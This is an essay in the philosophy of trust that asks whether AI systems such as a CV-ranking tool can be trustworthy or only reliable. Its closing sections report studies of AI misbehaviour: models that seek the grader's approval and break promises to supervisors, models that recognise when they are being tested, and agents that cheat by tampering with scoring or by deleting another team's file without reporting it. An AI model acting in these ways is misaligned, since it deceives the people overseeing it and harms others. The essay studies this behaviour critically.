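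Dorsch and Deroy think that moral character can stand in for a track record. If your partner has never cut hair, you have no evidence of their skill, but you might let them cut yours because you know they will be careful. Developers can get that evidence for a machine-learning tool by testing it against known answers. On this view, the screener needs a reliability score with each result and an explanation of that score. It matters a great deal to her whether the tool is 80 per cent or 20 per cent confident that a case scores 18. It would also help her to know that the tool's confidence would fall sharply if a parent had not recently been charged with a drug offence. Dorsch and Deroy cite experiments in which confidence scores helped people decide when to rely on an AI system.

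The thought experiment is convincing about the adviser, but the proposed remedy has problems. One of their examples of a reliability score is the F1-score, which combines precision P, the share of selected cases that are right, with recall R, the share of right cases that the system selects:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the ranking tool shortlists forty applicants, thirty of them suitable, and misses another twenty suitable ones, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is about 0.67. The F1 score describes the whole batch, so the recruiter cannot use it to decide which CVs to reread. Dorsch and Deroy also mention probabilities for individual cases, which are more useful if they separate the tool's correct judgements from its mistakes. In the Princeton researchers' GAIA tests, the most accurate agent's probabilities did this barely better than chance.

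Their argument also applies only where there is a "ground truth", a set of correct answers against which to test the system. A high reliability score is reassuring only to the extent that those answers are right. The Allegheny tool predicts whether child welfare services will become involved with a family in the long term, which is not the same as whether a child is in danger. It might predict the agency's involvement very well and still miss children whom the agency overlooks. An employer has a similar problem, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

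Dorsch and Deroy argue that developing morally trustworthy AI is unethical because it encourages trust in something that cannot be trustworthy. They propose that scientists and policymakers avoid the word "trustworthy" wherever "reliable" would mean the same. Durán and Pozzi report related worries from other critics. Joanna Bryson warns that companies will blame their software for harm the companies themselves caused. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt fear that talk of trusting medical AI will erode the deeper trust that patients place in doctors.

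The charge is fair against an employer who tells applicants that its software cares about them. It is much weaker against one who calls the software "trustworthy" when applicants take that to mean "well tested". Dorsch and Deroy set aside trust in AI purely as a source of information, which they allow might be justified, and a recruiter may trust a ranking tool only in that way. They go too far, however, in saying that vulnerability to AI can never be justified. They argue that a system's reliability gives us some reason to trust it, but that its inability to act for moral reasons always defeats that reason. This may show that we should not trust the system morally, but not that we should not rely on it. A patient on a ventilator is extremely vulnerable to the machine, yet its reliability can justify using it even though nobody thinks it means well.

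### Trust as a property of reliance

The derivative version keeps the word "trust" but uses it differently. In Taddeo's account, trust is a "second-order" property, a property of a relation between two parties. If P(A, B, g) stands for buyer A purchasing good g from seller B, then T(P(A, B, g)) means that the purchase takes place with trust. Trust reduces the buyer's effort, because the buyer can leave the work to the seller without supervising it.

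Taddeo argues that a simpler two-place relation T(A, B), "A trusts B", would imply that anyone who trusts a seller on eBay also trusts them to be a good lawyer or astronaut. That is true, but philosophers usually use a three-place relation, "A trusts B *to do* something", which avoids the problem without making trust a property of another relation. The better argument for Taddeo's approach is that it makes trust measurable.

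Let x be the resources the trusting agent spends on supervising or replacing the other, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. Taddeo sets the level of trust, y, at

y = (1 − 2x)³.

Trust falls from 1 through 0 to −1, which represents complete distrust. Taddeo allows other odd powers, with higher ones representing friendlier surroundings, in which agents normally supervise each other less. If rereading every CV counts as x = 1, the formula gives the following levels of trust in the ranking tool:

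| Share of CVs reread | Trust with the third power | Trust with the fifth power |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| 100% | −1 | −1 |

Rereading a tenth of the CVs indicates less trust in a friendly setting than elsewhere, as Taddeo intends, because less checking is normal there. But rereading 75 per cent indicates less distrust in the friendly setting than elsewhere, which makes little sense. Taddeo chooses the curve for its general shape and does not derive it from anything more basic, so the exact values mean little. The formula mainly expresses the idea that the more we trust, the less we check.

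In the version published in *Minds and Machines* in 2026, Ferrario applies this idea to people who use AI. People want their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. It is appropriate when they follow the system's correct outputs and reject the incorrect ones. It is efficient when they do so without wasting time and effort, and trust measures this efficiency. It is calibrated when it results from what the system can actually do.

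Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. He and his colleagues all follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But Bob also studies the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has a data engineer build him a special interface, because "you can never be too sure". His reliance is as appropriate as his colleagues' but less efficient, so on Ferrario's account he trusts the system less. His reliance may become more efficient later if what he learns lets him check less.

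On this account, trust depends on expected gain as well as monitoring. A hospital may require its doctors to make certain checks however much they trust the system, but a doctor's trust can still grow with her confidence, because she then expects to gain more from relying on the system. If a success is worth G, a failure loses L and her confidence is p, the expected gain is pG − (1 − p)L. Suppose a good shortlist is worth €1,000 to an employer and a bad one costs €2,000. A recruiter who is 90 per cent confident in the ranking tool expects to gain €700, and one who is 95 per cent confident expects to gain €850. If they check equally often, the second recruiter trusts the tool more.

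One odd consequence is that if a good shortlist becomes worth €2,000, the first recruiter's expected gain rises to €1,600 and her level of trust rises with it, although she is no more confident in the tool. Ferrario accepts that, other things being equal, we trust more when we stand to gain more. In ordinary speech, though, we might say that someone with more to gain is more willing to take a chance, not that she trusts more.

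Forced reliance causes a more serious problem. An applicant who badly needs a job may have a great deal to gain, and she doesn't monitor the tool because she can't. The account seems to imply that she trusts it a lot, even if she thinks it is poor and resents having to use it. Ferrario could reply that the theory is meant for people like Bob, who can use their own judgement instead of the system's. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes people like the applicant, who have the most to lose.

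Durán and Pozzi raise another objection to an earlier version of the theory, on which reliance becomes trust once the user stops monitoring. They ask why reliance should need constant monitoring, since we rely on many things without checking them. Ferrario's newer version avoids the question by making trust a matter of degree within reliance. A drawback is that this version implies people trust every floor they walk across without checking it. Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically.

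For Ferrario, a trustworthy system is one whose capabilities, including safety, fairness and transparency, give people reason to rely on it with a high level of trust. This does not reduce trustworthiness to reliability, so one can accept Ferrario's account of trust and still reject the identity version.

### Knowing that an opaque system is reliable

Every version of the reliability view requires a way to tell whether a system is reliable. This is difficult when nobody can follow how the system reaches its results. One response is to make it transparent, for instance with a second program that explains the first. But the second program may be wrong or biased too, and checking it with a third raises the same problem.

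Computational reliabilism avoids this regress. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek developed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán and Pozzi explain how it applies to AI. It builds on reliabilism, the view in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain the process. People can be justified in believing what they see without knowing how their eyes work. Similarly, a doctor may be justified in believing the output of an opaque system if the system produces scientifically valid results more often than not.

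Evidence for this comes from three kinds of "reliability indicator". Technical indicators include the quality of the data and the results of validation tests. Scientific indicators concern whether the system draws on well-supported theories and findings. Social indicators concern whether its results survive criticism from other experts. For example, the company BenevolentAI used its system to identify baricitinib, an existing drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them. The researchers could discuss this risk without knowing how the system worked internally. For the ranking tool, the corresponding evidence might be test results on past applications, research on which qualifications predict good work, and audits by people with no stake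 in the sale.

These indicators are useful partly because they are largely independent, so a mistake in one need not affect the rest. But an employer will rarely have all of them, and may give too much weight to the few it has. Durán and Pozzi call this "the tyranny of the few", and it would benefit a provider that publishes an excellent accuracy figure and nothing else.

The main objection concerns rare but serious failures. Suppose a diagnostic system usually agrees with human oncologists but misses one patient's cancer. It still counts as reliable because it produces valid results more often than not. Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors would be entitled to keep relying on it. A reliabilist can answer that oncologists make such mistakes too, and that one error in many thousands of diagnoses may be no reason to stop. This is plausible, but "more often than not" is then far too low a standard,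 since a system that was right 51 per cent of the time would meet it. A sensible standard would also depend on how much harm a mistake does, which reliability alone does not measure.

Another question is which process has to be reliable, which philosophers call the generality problem. If the ranking tool does much worse with foreign diplomas, "ranking applicants" may be a very reliable process while "ranking applicants with foreign diplomas" is not. A recruiter who knows only the tool's overall reliability might seem justified in believing its ranking of a nurse who trained in Manila, but once she knows its reliability for foreign diplomas, she should read the CV herself.

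## The objection that trust needs a motive, a commitment or a duty

Suppose a recruiter knew exactly how reliable the ranking tool was for every kind of applicant, including nurses who trained in Manila. Most philosophers of trust would say she still did not know whether it was trustworthy. They think a party can be perfectly reliable without deserving trust, and their evidence is mostly stories about people.

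### Kant's neighbours and the sexist employer

*The Metaphysics of Trust* cites Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk, as people who relied on someone without trusting him. The women who work for the sexist employer in Potter's example also seem to rely on him without trusting him, since he treats them well only because he fears legal sanctions. Many would call his behaviour reliable but not trustworthy "in any genuine sense", according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust.

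There was nothing wrong with Kant's motives, but he did not owe his neighbours a punctual walk, so his case suggests that trustworthiness requires a commitment or a duty. The employer owes his staff fair treatment and provides it, but for a bad reason, which suggests that trustworthiness requires a good motive. Some accounts of trust explain only one of these cases.

A defender of the reliability view can reply that reliability is always relative to conditions, and that the employer treats women well only where someone enforces the law. His staff can expect worse treatment if parliament repeals the law, or if he finds a way to underpay them that no court would notice. Perhaps they withhold trust because he is unreliable across the conditions they care about, and his motive matters only as evidence of this unreliability.

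The encyclopedia gives a second version of the story that is harder to answer this way. In it, the employer treats his female staff well because he enjoys having sexual fantasies about them and does not want them to leave. This version is aimed at Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account, on which trustworthy people want a relationship to continue and so make the other person's interests part of their own. The employer's interest in keeping his staff might be very stable, and it does not depend on the law. Yet the women would surely stop trusting him if they learned why he employed them. A defender of reliability could reply that he is reliable at paying them but unreliable at respecting them, which they also want. That is fair, but the defender is then counting the man's thoughts as part of what he has to get right, and so concedes that conduct alone is not enough.

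### Goodwill

On Baier's account, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill towards us or towards what we have entrusted to them. A trustworthy person is competent and acts from that goodwill. The account is attractive mainly because it explains Baier's test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feeling betrayed is the right response when someone lets us down after we relied on them to act from goodwill, as opposed to selfishness, ill will or indifferent habit. Kant's neighbours relied on a habit and the employer's staff rely on his fear, so neither case involves trust.

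But goodwill does not seem necessary for trust. I can ask a stranger on a train to watch my bag without supposing he feels kindly towards me. His commitment to common decency may be enough.

Relying on someone's goodwill does not seem sufficient for trust either. The best-known counterexample is Richard Holton's confidence trickster, who might tell a passer-by that his child is ill and count on her kindness to make her hand over money. He relies on her goodwill but does not trust her. Zac Cogley responds by adding that the person who trusts must believe the other *owes* them goodwill, which the trickster does not believe.

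Unwelcome trust creates another difficulty. If a new colleague counts on you to cover all his late shifts, you will object to his counting on you but not to his thinking you kind. In 1996 Karen Jones therefore added the condition that we expect the other person to be "favorably moved" by the thought that we are counting on them. But good intentions can go with bad values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* describes a third sexist employer, who sincerely cares about his female staff and spares them hard tasks that he thinks would frustrate them but that they would welcome. His staff can see that he means well and still not trust him.

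Jones later gave up the goodwill account because she could not find a satisfactory meaning for "goodwill". Friendly feeling is too narrow a meaning, since we trust many people who have none for us. But Jones worried that the term becomes "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive if it also covers conscientiousness and similar motives.

A tool that ranks CVs has no goodwill in either sense, which is one of Ryan's reasons for denying that AI can be trusted. *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024) treats this consequence as a defect of the account. They argue that some AI systems diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do, and that people who do not trust those systems may refuse to rely on them, so we need an account on which AI can be trustworthy now. But the benefit to patients does not show that "trust" is the right word for the attitude they should have. Evidence that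 a system finds tumours might be just as effective in persuading them to rely on it, whether or not that reliance counts as trust.

### The participant stance

Holton's own account defines trust by the attitude of the person who trusts. Trusting someone means relying on them from the "participant stance", in which we treat them as a person responsible for what they do and are ready to feel betrayed if they fail us. The trickster does not trust the passer-by, because he will not feel betrayed if she keeps her money. Kant's neighbours did not trust him either, because they were not ready to feel betrayed if he took his walk late.

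The main objection is that being ready to feel betrayed does not make the feeling appropriate. If a babysitter is late because her train broke down, a parent who feels betrayed has made a mistake, and Holton's account does not obviously explain why. Katherine Hawley adds that we can take the participant stance towards someone and rely on them without trusting them. Her partner might come to rely on her to make dinner every night while knowing that she does not want dinner to become a matter of trust.

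Margaret Urban Walker developed the idea by distinguishing predictive expectations, about what someone will do, from normative ones, about what they should do. For Walker, to trust people is to hold them to a normative expectation, and they are trustworthy if they act as they should. She allows that they may do so from many motives, including fear of penalties. That seems to make Potter's employer trustworthy after all, at least while he acts as he should.

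Other philosophers, including Jones in her later work, hold that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. This view is attractive for close relationships, but it requires the trusted person to know about the trust, and Baier thought that we trust people all the time without their knowing it.

None of this helps an employer choose between two ranking tools. An applicant who swears at the software after a rejection may briefly take the participant stance towards it, but that does not make the software responsible for the result. A provider could add a line to a language model's instructions saying that the applicant's career depends on the ranking. This might change the output, but that would not be enough to show that the model had found her dependence on it a compelling reason.

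### Commitments

Hawley's account of trust does not require a motive. To trust someone to do something, we need only believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it. Kelp and Simion retell her example of a colleague, John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. After a few months you may reasonably plan your lunch around them, and be disappointed if he brings none one day. But he never made a commitment to feed you, so you, like Kant's neighbours, have no right to feel betrayed.

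Hawley understands commitments broadly. They may be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, they may come with a role, and they need not be made to the person who trusts. For example, if your daughter's friend promises to take her home from a party, you can trust the friend to do it.

Hawley's account also explains distrust. It holds that we distrust people when we think they have a commitment and do not rely on them to meet it. This explains how we can distrust a careless babysitter who wishes nobody any harm. If trust were reliance on goodwill, distrust should involve expecting ill will.

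In Andrew Kirton's counterexample, a sailor's ship has sunk and the rescuers have a duty to save the officers first, but the officers are fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men are struggling in the water. The sailor trusts the rescuers to ignore their duty, and feels betrayed when they follow it. If this is trust, people can trust others to break a commitment. Hawley could answer that the rescuers also had an implicit commitment to save whoever was in most danger. That is plausible, but if we can always find a commitment to match the trust, the account explains less than it seems to. In Jason D'Cruz's counterexample, which concerns distrust, a financier buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. He thinks they are committed to repaying and does not rely on them to do it, so on Hawley's account he distrusts them, though he may just be placing a bet.

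Since motives don't matter on this account, Potter's employer is trustworthy with respect to fair treatment as long as he treats his staff fairly. Some readers will take this as a refutation of the account. It seems less strange given that his staff can trust him to pay them properly without trusting him to be a decent man.

The ranking tool makes no promises. If we treated its design as a commitment to certain results, a tool designed to ignore foreign diplomas would keep its commitments by ignoring them. The provider's commitments are much clearer. If the provider states in its documents that the tool can read nursing diplomas from the Philippines, a hospital can trust the company to have made that true. A cautious provider might promise very little so that it has few promises to break. But because commitments can come with a role, a company that sells software "for recruitment" may have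 committed itself to more than it states in the small print.

### Discretion

Philip Nickel bases his account of trust in medical AI on the idea that trusting someone means giving them discretion. Doctors trust a system when they give it discretionary authority over a medical question, such as what is wrong with a patient or how to treat them. The system does not need feelings for this. The account still separates trust from much ordinary reliance, such as relying on a microwave door to open, because we do not give the door any question to decide.

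The account fits the ranking tool well. A recruiter who reads only the top 40 of 800 applications has given the tool authority to decide which 760 she will not read. If she rereads every application and uses the ranking only to decide where to start, she has given it very little authority.

Yet we can give discretion without trust. Two cricket captains let a coin decide who bats first without trusting it, and they use it because it has no tendency to get anything right. A recruiter may let the tool decide because she has no time to read 800 CVs, even if she thinks the tool is poor. A defender of the account could require her to expect a good answer and to be entitled to expect it, but then the account depends largely on that entitlement, and we need to know where it comes from. It might come from the people who chose the tool's criteria and sold it as fit for the job. That would agree with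 Nickel's earlier view of engineers, who stand behind the artefacts we rely on.

The applicant's position is different again. She has not given the tool any discretion. The employer gave it discretion over her.

### Obligations that come from functions

Kelp and Simion define trustworthiness as a disposition to live up to one's obligations. Someone is trustworthy to pick up the children from school if she is disposed to meet her obligation to do so. The definition requires obligations but no particular motive, and it is not obvious that software has any obligations.

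One reply to this objection is that anything with a function has obligations of a kind. A human heart's function is to pump blood. It should therefore beat at a certain rate, and when it does so in normal conditions, properly connected to arteries and veins, it should pump blood. This "should" does not imply that hearts have intentions. Similarly, a satnav's function is to guide drivers to their destinations. If nobody installs it, it guides no one but violates no obligation, because it was never in normal conditions.

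*Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026) summarises the account, on which an AI system can get its functions in two ways. Design functions come from the intentions of its designers. "Etiological" functions come from a history of success. Suppose earlier ranking tools found suitable candidates, employers benefited, and companies still make such tools partly for that reason. Then finding suitable candidates is a function of ranking tools, whatever the designers of a particular tool intended. A tool designed to ignore foreign diplomas would therefore perform its design function but fail to do what a ranking tool should. This improves on the idea that a tool is committed only to what its design specifies.

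The resulting property is close to reliability. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a trustworthy one, on this account, is disposed to do what its function requires under normal conditions. The account adds that the requirement comes from the system's function. Kelp and Simion argue that this matters because a norm entitles us to expect something of a system, not just to predict what it will do. If betrayal is the failure of such an expectation, then an AI system can betray us.

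That last step is doubtful. The "should" that applies to hearts is not a duty owed to anyone. A man with heart failure has a heart that does not work as it should, but it would be odd for him to feel betrayed by it, except figuratively. Kelp and Simion also point out that people ordinarily say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one. Anyone who thinks trust requires possible betrayal has to account for this. Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust offers a way to do so without treating these people as mistaken, since on this account they mean only that they rely on the car and expect it to work.

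J. Adam Carter posed a dilemma about which functions of an AI system create the relevant obligations. Some systems have representational functions, meaning that they are supposed to get something right about the world, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Others do not, such as AlphaCode, which is meant to write useful programs, and YouTube's recommender system, which is meant to keep people watching. If only representational functions create the obligations, AlphaCode cannot be trustworthy however good its programs are. If every function creates them, YouTube's recommender could be maximally trustworthy while spreading conspiracy theories, as long as people kept watching. Rune Nyrup also raised the second problem.

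Kelp and Simion accept that every function counts. They reply that the recommender would be maximally trustworthy *at keeping people watching*, but not trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not its function. They compare it to a "trustworthy gang member" who swiftly carries out a murder his boss ordered. The murder is abhorrent, but he is trustworthy as a gang member.

The comparison works for "gang member" because that phrase names a role that determines the tasks, which "AI" does not. When the European Commission talks about trustworthy AI, it plainly does not mean systems that are good at whatever their owners want. The gang's victims would not call the gang member trustworthy, and an applicant is often closer to their position than to the boss's, because the tool ranks her on someone else's behalf.

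Nyrup instead derives a system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. A human who sorts CVs must not discriminate by age, so a tool that takes over the sorting must not do so either. Kelp and Simion object that machines also took over human roles in factories, and we do not think that moral norms apply to those machines. In their view, moral norms apply to *our use* of AI. If a recommender promotes conspiracy theories, we have a reason to modify it or stop using it, but this does not make it less trustworthy. An engineer might answer that a welding robot should not burn the people who work beside it, and that it inherited this requirement from human welders. The two sides then disagree mostly about whether the requirement belongs to the robot or to its owner. This affects whether the robot should be called untrustworthy, but both sides would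 want it fixed.

### Full agency or mere reliability

Purves, Sturm and Madock set out a dilemma for these accounts in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*. If trustworthiness requires full agency, talk of trustworthy AI is nonsense. If it does not, trustworthiness tends to become mere reliability, and a good hammer is trustworthy too. Accounts based on goodwill or the participant stance lead to the first result, and Kelp and Simion's account comes close to the second.

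In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst (2025) shows that the same split appears in the theory of virtue. "Reliabilist" virtues are dispositions to succeed, such as an archer's skill at hitting the target. "Responsibilist" virtues depend on good motivation. Ohlhorst considers the first kind the easiest to build into AI and thinks many existing systems lack the resources for the second.

One response is that trust comes in degrees. Herman Tavani distinguishes four levels of trust, corresponding to four levels of ethical agency. At the lowest, we trust a device only to behave predictably. At the second, we trust safeguards that its designers built in. At the third, we trust a system to process and apply ethical principles, and at the fourth, we trust a conscious agent much as we trust a person. A ranking tool that deletes dates of birth before scoring CVs would be at the second level. But the second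 level might simply be the first with more requirements for the device to meet.

Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues propose that trust in AI differs in kind from trust in people and has different criteria. Both require reliability, but trust between people also requires goodwill or moral obligation, while trust in AI requires ethical properties, including fairness, transparency, privacy and respect for human autonomy. Designers can build at least some of these properties into a system without the system having to care about them. This avoids both horns of the dilemma, because software can meet the criteria but accuracy alone is not enough.

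Song and colleagues object that some items on the list are not properties of algorithms. People are accountable for a ranking, and people decide how long to keep applicants' data. We can also ask why these properties should count as grounds for *trust*. We could add fairness and transparency to the requirements for a hiring tool and test whether it meets them reliably. Unless something else distinguishes trust from reliance on a tool that meets a demanding specification, the proposal differs from the reliability view mainly in vocabulary.

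### Trust in makers and institutions

Another reply to the objection is that people and institutions can supply any motive, commitment or duty that the software lacks.

Purves and colleagues understand AI as a complex system embedded in an institution. They restrict their account to decisions about whether someone qualifies for some benefit or harm, which include hiring decisions but not moves in a chess game. A trustworthy system of this kind is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence that it does both. A hospital's recruitment system could meet the second condition even if its software did not, for example if recruiters noticed that the software was misreading foreign diplomas and reread those applications themselves. This condition rules out a hammer but does not require a person, since a hospital can respond to moral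 facts.

Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, reach a similar position through analogy. They hold that trust in its original sense exists between people, but that we can also speak of trusting an AI system because it belongs to a network in which people still play a fundamental part, much as we call a diet healthy because of its connection with healthy people. They conclude that regulation should define trustworthy AI to cover everyone involved in making it, not just the software.

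Song and colleagues name four parts of such a network: the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the surrounding social and legal institutions. Each needs different qualities. The technology has to be reliable, while companies and professionals have to act responsibly. To judge the whole when some parts are good and others bad, Song and colleagues rank the relevant qualities, measure each on its own scale and set a minimum for each. The minimums matter because an average can be fairly high even when one part is bad. Suppose we scored the four parts of a hospital's recruitment system from 0 to 1 and gave the technology 0.95, the provider 0.9, the recruiters 0.9 and the means of complaint 0.1. The average would be about 0.71, but with a minimum of 0.5 for each part, the system would fail because applicants have little means of challenging a mistake.

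In reply to Song's original version of the network account, Kelp and Simion argued that a network can treat people unjustly even if all its parts work well. The provider might mean well, the tool might be reliable, and every recruiter might be conscientious, yet the hospital might still turn away older nurses because of how the parts fit together. Setting a minimum score for each part does not solve this problem unless one of the scores covers outcomes for applicants.

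Among institutions, a provider that removes age bias from its tool only because it fears a fine is much like Potter's employer. If trustworthiness requires good motives, the fine can make the provider reliable but not trustworthy. Many applicants would be content with a reliable provider, but they have a practical reason to care about its motives. A company that fears only fines will have little reason to fix a fault that no regulator is likely to find, and much of what a ranking tool does to rejected applicants is hard to detect.

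### A tool that discriminates reliably

Suppose a hospital trains a ranking tool to predict which applicants its managers would have shortlisted in the past. The managers rarely shortlisted nurses over fifty. The tool matches 98% of their choices, gives the same result each time, and works with every CV layout, while ranking nearly all the older nurses near the bottom.

Whether this tool is reliable depends on the requirement. It predicts the managers' choices very reliably but is unreliable at finding the nurses who would do the job best. Calling the tool "reliable" in a test report could be accurate and still mislead an applicant, who would naturally assume that the requirement was to assess her ability.

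Defenders of the reliability view reply that the hospital specified the wrong requirement. It should have required the tool to rank nurses by their ability to do the job, without discriminating by age. The tool fails badly by that standard, so it is neither reliable in the relevant sense nor trustworthy. We can reach this conclusion without asking about the tool's motives.

This is a good reply to most cases in which a system does the wrong thing very consistently. But it requires a way to tell good requirements from bad ones, and reliability cannot provide one, since a system can reliably meet either kind. The hospital's requirement was wrong because the hospital owes applicants fair consideration. The specification therefore has to meet a duty that the reliability view left out of its definition of trustworthiness.

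Adding the word "fair" to the specification is not enough either. Suppose the hospital can shortlist 100 nurses from 600 applicants under fifty, of whom 60 are fully qualified, and 200 older applicants, of whom 40 are. If the tool selects exactly the qualified applicants, it shortlists 10 per cent of the younger group and 20 per cent of the older one. If the hospital instead requires equal rates, the tool has to shortlist 12.5 per cent of each group, or 75 younger and 25 older applicants. At least 15 qualified older nurses then lose their places to younger ones who are not fully qualified. A tool could meet either requirement with perfect reliability, but not both. Most people would prefer to select the qualified applicants in this example, but the choice is harder when the measure of who is "qualified" may itself be biased. In either case, someone has to make the choice on moral or legal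 grounds before testing can begin.

A defender of the reliability view can accept all this. People have duties, the duties determine the specification, and the tool only has to meet it. This is sensible for a simple tool, but it works only in situations the specification covers. Suppose a nurse's CV has a four-year gap because she was in prison for treating wounded protesters, and nobody at the provider thought of such a case. A recruiter with some goodwill towards applicants will ask about the gap. Motives are useful largely because they guide people in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. A tool built on a large language model might handle the CV just as sensibly, but the employer would then be depending on how the model behaves where neither the specification nor the tests gave any guidance.

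## The objection that past reliability does not reveal a system's aims

How a model handles a CV that nobody anticipated depends partly on its aims. Here, a system's aim is whatever its behaviour follows when things that usually occur together no longer do, so a system can have an aim without feelings or intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known cases. A program that earned rewards for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. An image classifier for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both looked successful on their training data.

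A ranking tool could go wrong in the same way. Suppose most of the successful nurses in its training data came through one agency, which puts every CV into the same template. A tool that had learned to identify good nurses and one that had learned to identify the template would rank the CVs in that data almost identically, but their rankings would differ at a hospital that does not use the agency.

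### From a good record to future conduct

The argument against judging a system by its record alone runs as follows:

1. We infer a system's reliability from how it has behaved.
2. Systems with different aims can behave in the same way in all the conditions we have observed.
3. In other conditions, those aims lead to different behaviour.
4. The system will meet some of those other conditions in use.
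5. Therefore a good record does not by itself show that the system will go on behaving well.

The fourth premise is true of only some systems. If a hospital's applicants always come from the same mix of agencies as those in the training data, the hospital may never find out which of the two tools it has bought, and the difference may not matter.

An engineer could make the same argument about a pump tested only in fresh water, but she knows what salt does to metal and therefore which further test to run. Nobody can list all the aims that a large model might have picked up in training. A wrong aim can also be harder to notice than corrosion, since a corroded pump tends to leak or stop, while a ranking tool with the wrong aim can keep producing shortlists that look professional.

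More tests of the same kind do not help. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its tool follows the template, and that either kind of tool would pass all of 300 ordinary tests. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after 300 passes is

P(template | passes) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1,

which is where it started. Now suppose the employer submits a strong nurse's CV in an unfamiliar layout. A tool that looks for good nurses would put her near the top 99 per cent of the time, and one that looks for the template would do so 20 per cent of the time. If she comes near the top, the probability that the tool follows the template falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.891), or about 2 per cent. If she doesn't, it rises to about 90 per cent. This one test is worth more than thousands of ordinary ones, but the employer has to think of the template before it can design the test.

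### Evidence that training leaves aims open

The second premise has direct experimental support. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about a "Model Spec", a statement of how a model should behave, and then on the usual examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents described, so no one could have predicted the difference from the examples alone.

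Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the rival aim of winning the approval of the "grader", the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model with this aim behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task that made them choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and finishing the work. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after training on the first set and 9 per cent after training on the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per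 cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the figures don't show how often a released product would break a promise. But an evaluator who saw only the copy with the 9 per cent rate might have called it fairly honest, without realising how much its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. Models can also sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

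### Competence and alignment as joint conditions

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) proposes that trust in an AI assistant is justified only if the assistant is competent, meaning that it can do what it is supposed to do, and aligned with its users' values and interests. An assistant that books holidays flawlessly would be competent but not aligned if it favoured airlines and hotels that had paid for privileged access to its users.

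The line between the competence and alignment conditions is not always clear. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant that gives convincing but unsafe advice after learning from an internet forum where non-experts discuss their health. They treat this as accidental misalignment, but calling it incompetence would be just as natural.

Manzini and colleagues also set conditions for developers, who need the competence to build a capable assistant and the "competence, motives and commitments" to build an aligned one. A related report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), called the two kinds of trust "competence trust" and "alignment trust", and described the second as trust that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. Manzini and colleagues require motives only of the developers. This is an improvement because it avoids the objection that software has no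 goodwill, while still requiring goodwill from people who could have it.

Since users cannot observe an assistant's aims, Manzini and colleagues want evidence from its design, from the developer's practices and from outside bodies. They accept that this evidence can only be a signal of trustworthiness, not full proof.

One argument for calling this trust rather than reliance is that uncertainty is characteristic of trust, whereas reliability means predictability, which is often hard to find in complex and opaque systems. This argument is weak, since a farmer is also uncertain about the weather but only relies on it. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* that talk of trust and trustworthiness is misplaced for AI, and for voice assistants in particular. Someone who agrees with them can still keep competence and alignment as conditions for sensible reliance.

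The account asks whether an assistant is aligned with its *users*, which is a more serious problem for hiring because the user of a ranking tool is the recruiter. If a recruiter disliked older nurses, a tool that perfectly served that recruiter's values and interests could meet both conditions, and the nurses would have no reason to trust it.

Later work has done more to measure alignment than to refine its definition. If alignment is separate from competence, we would expect some capable systems to do their tasks in ways their users would reject. Researchers have looked for such behavior by counting how often AI agents cheat.

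### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

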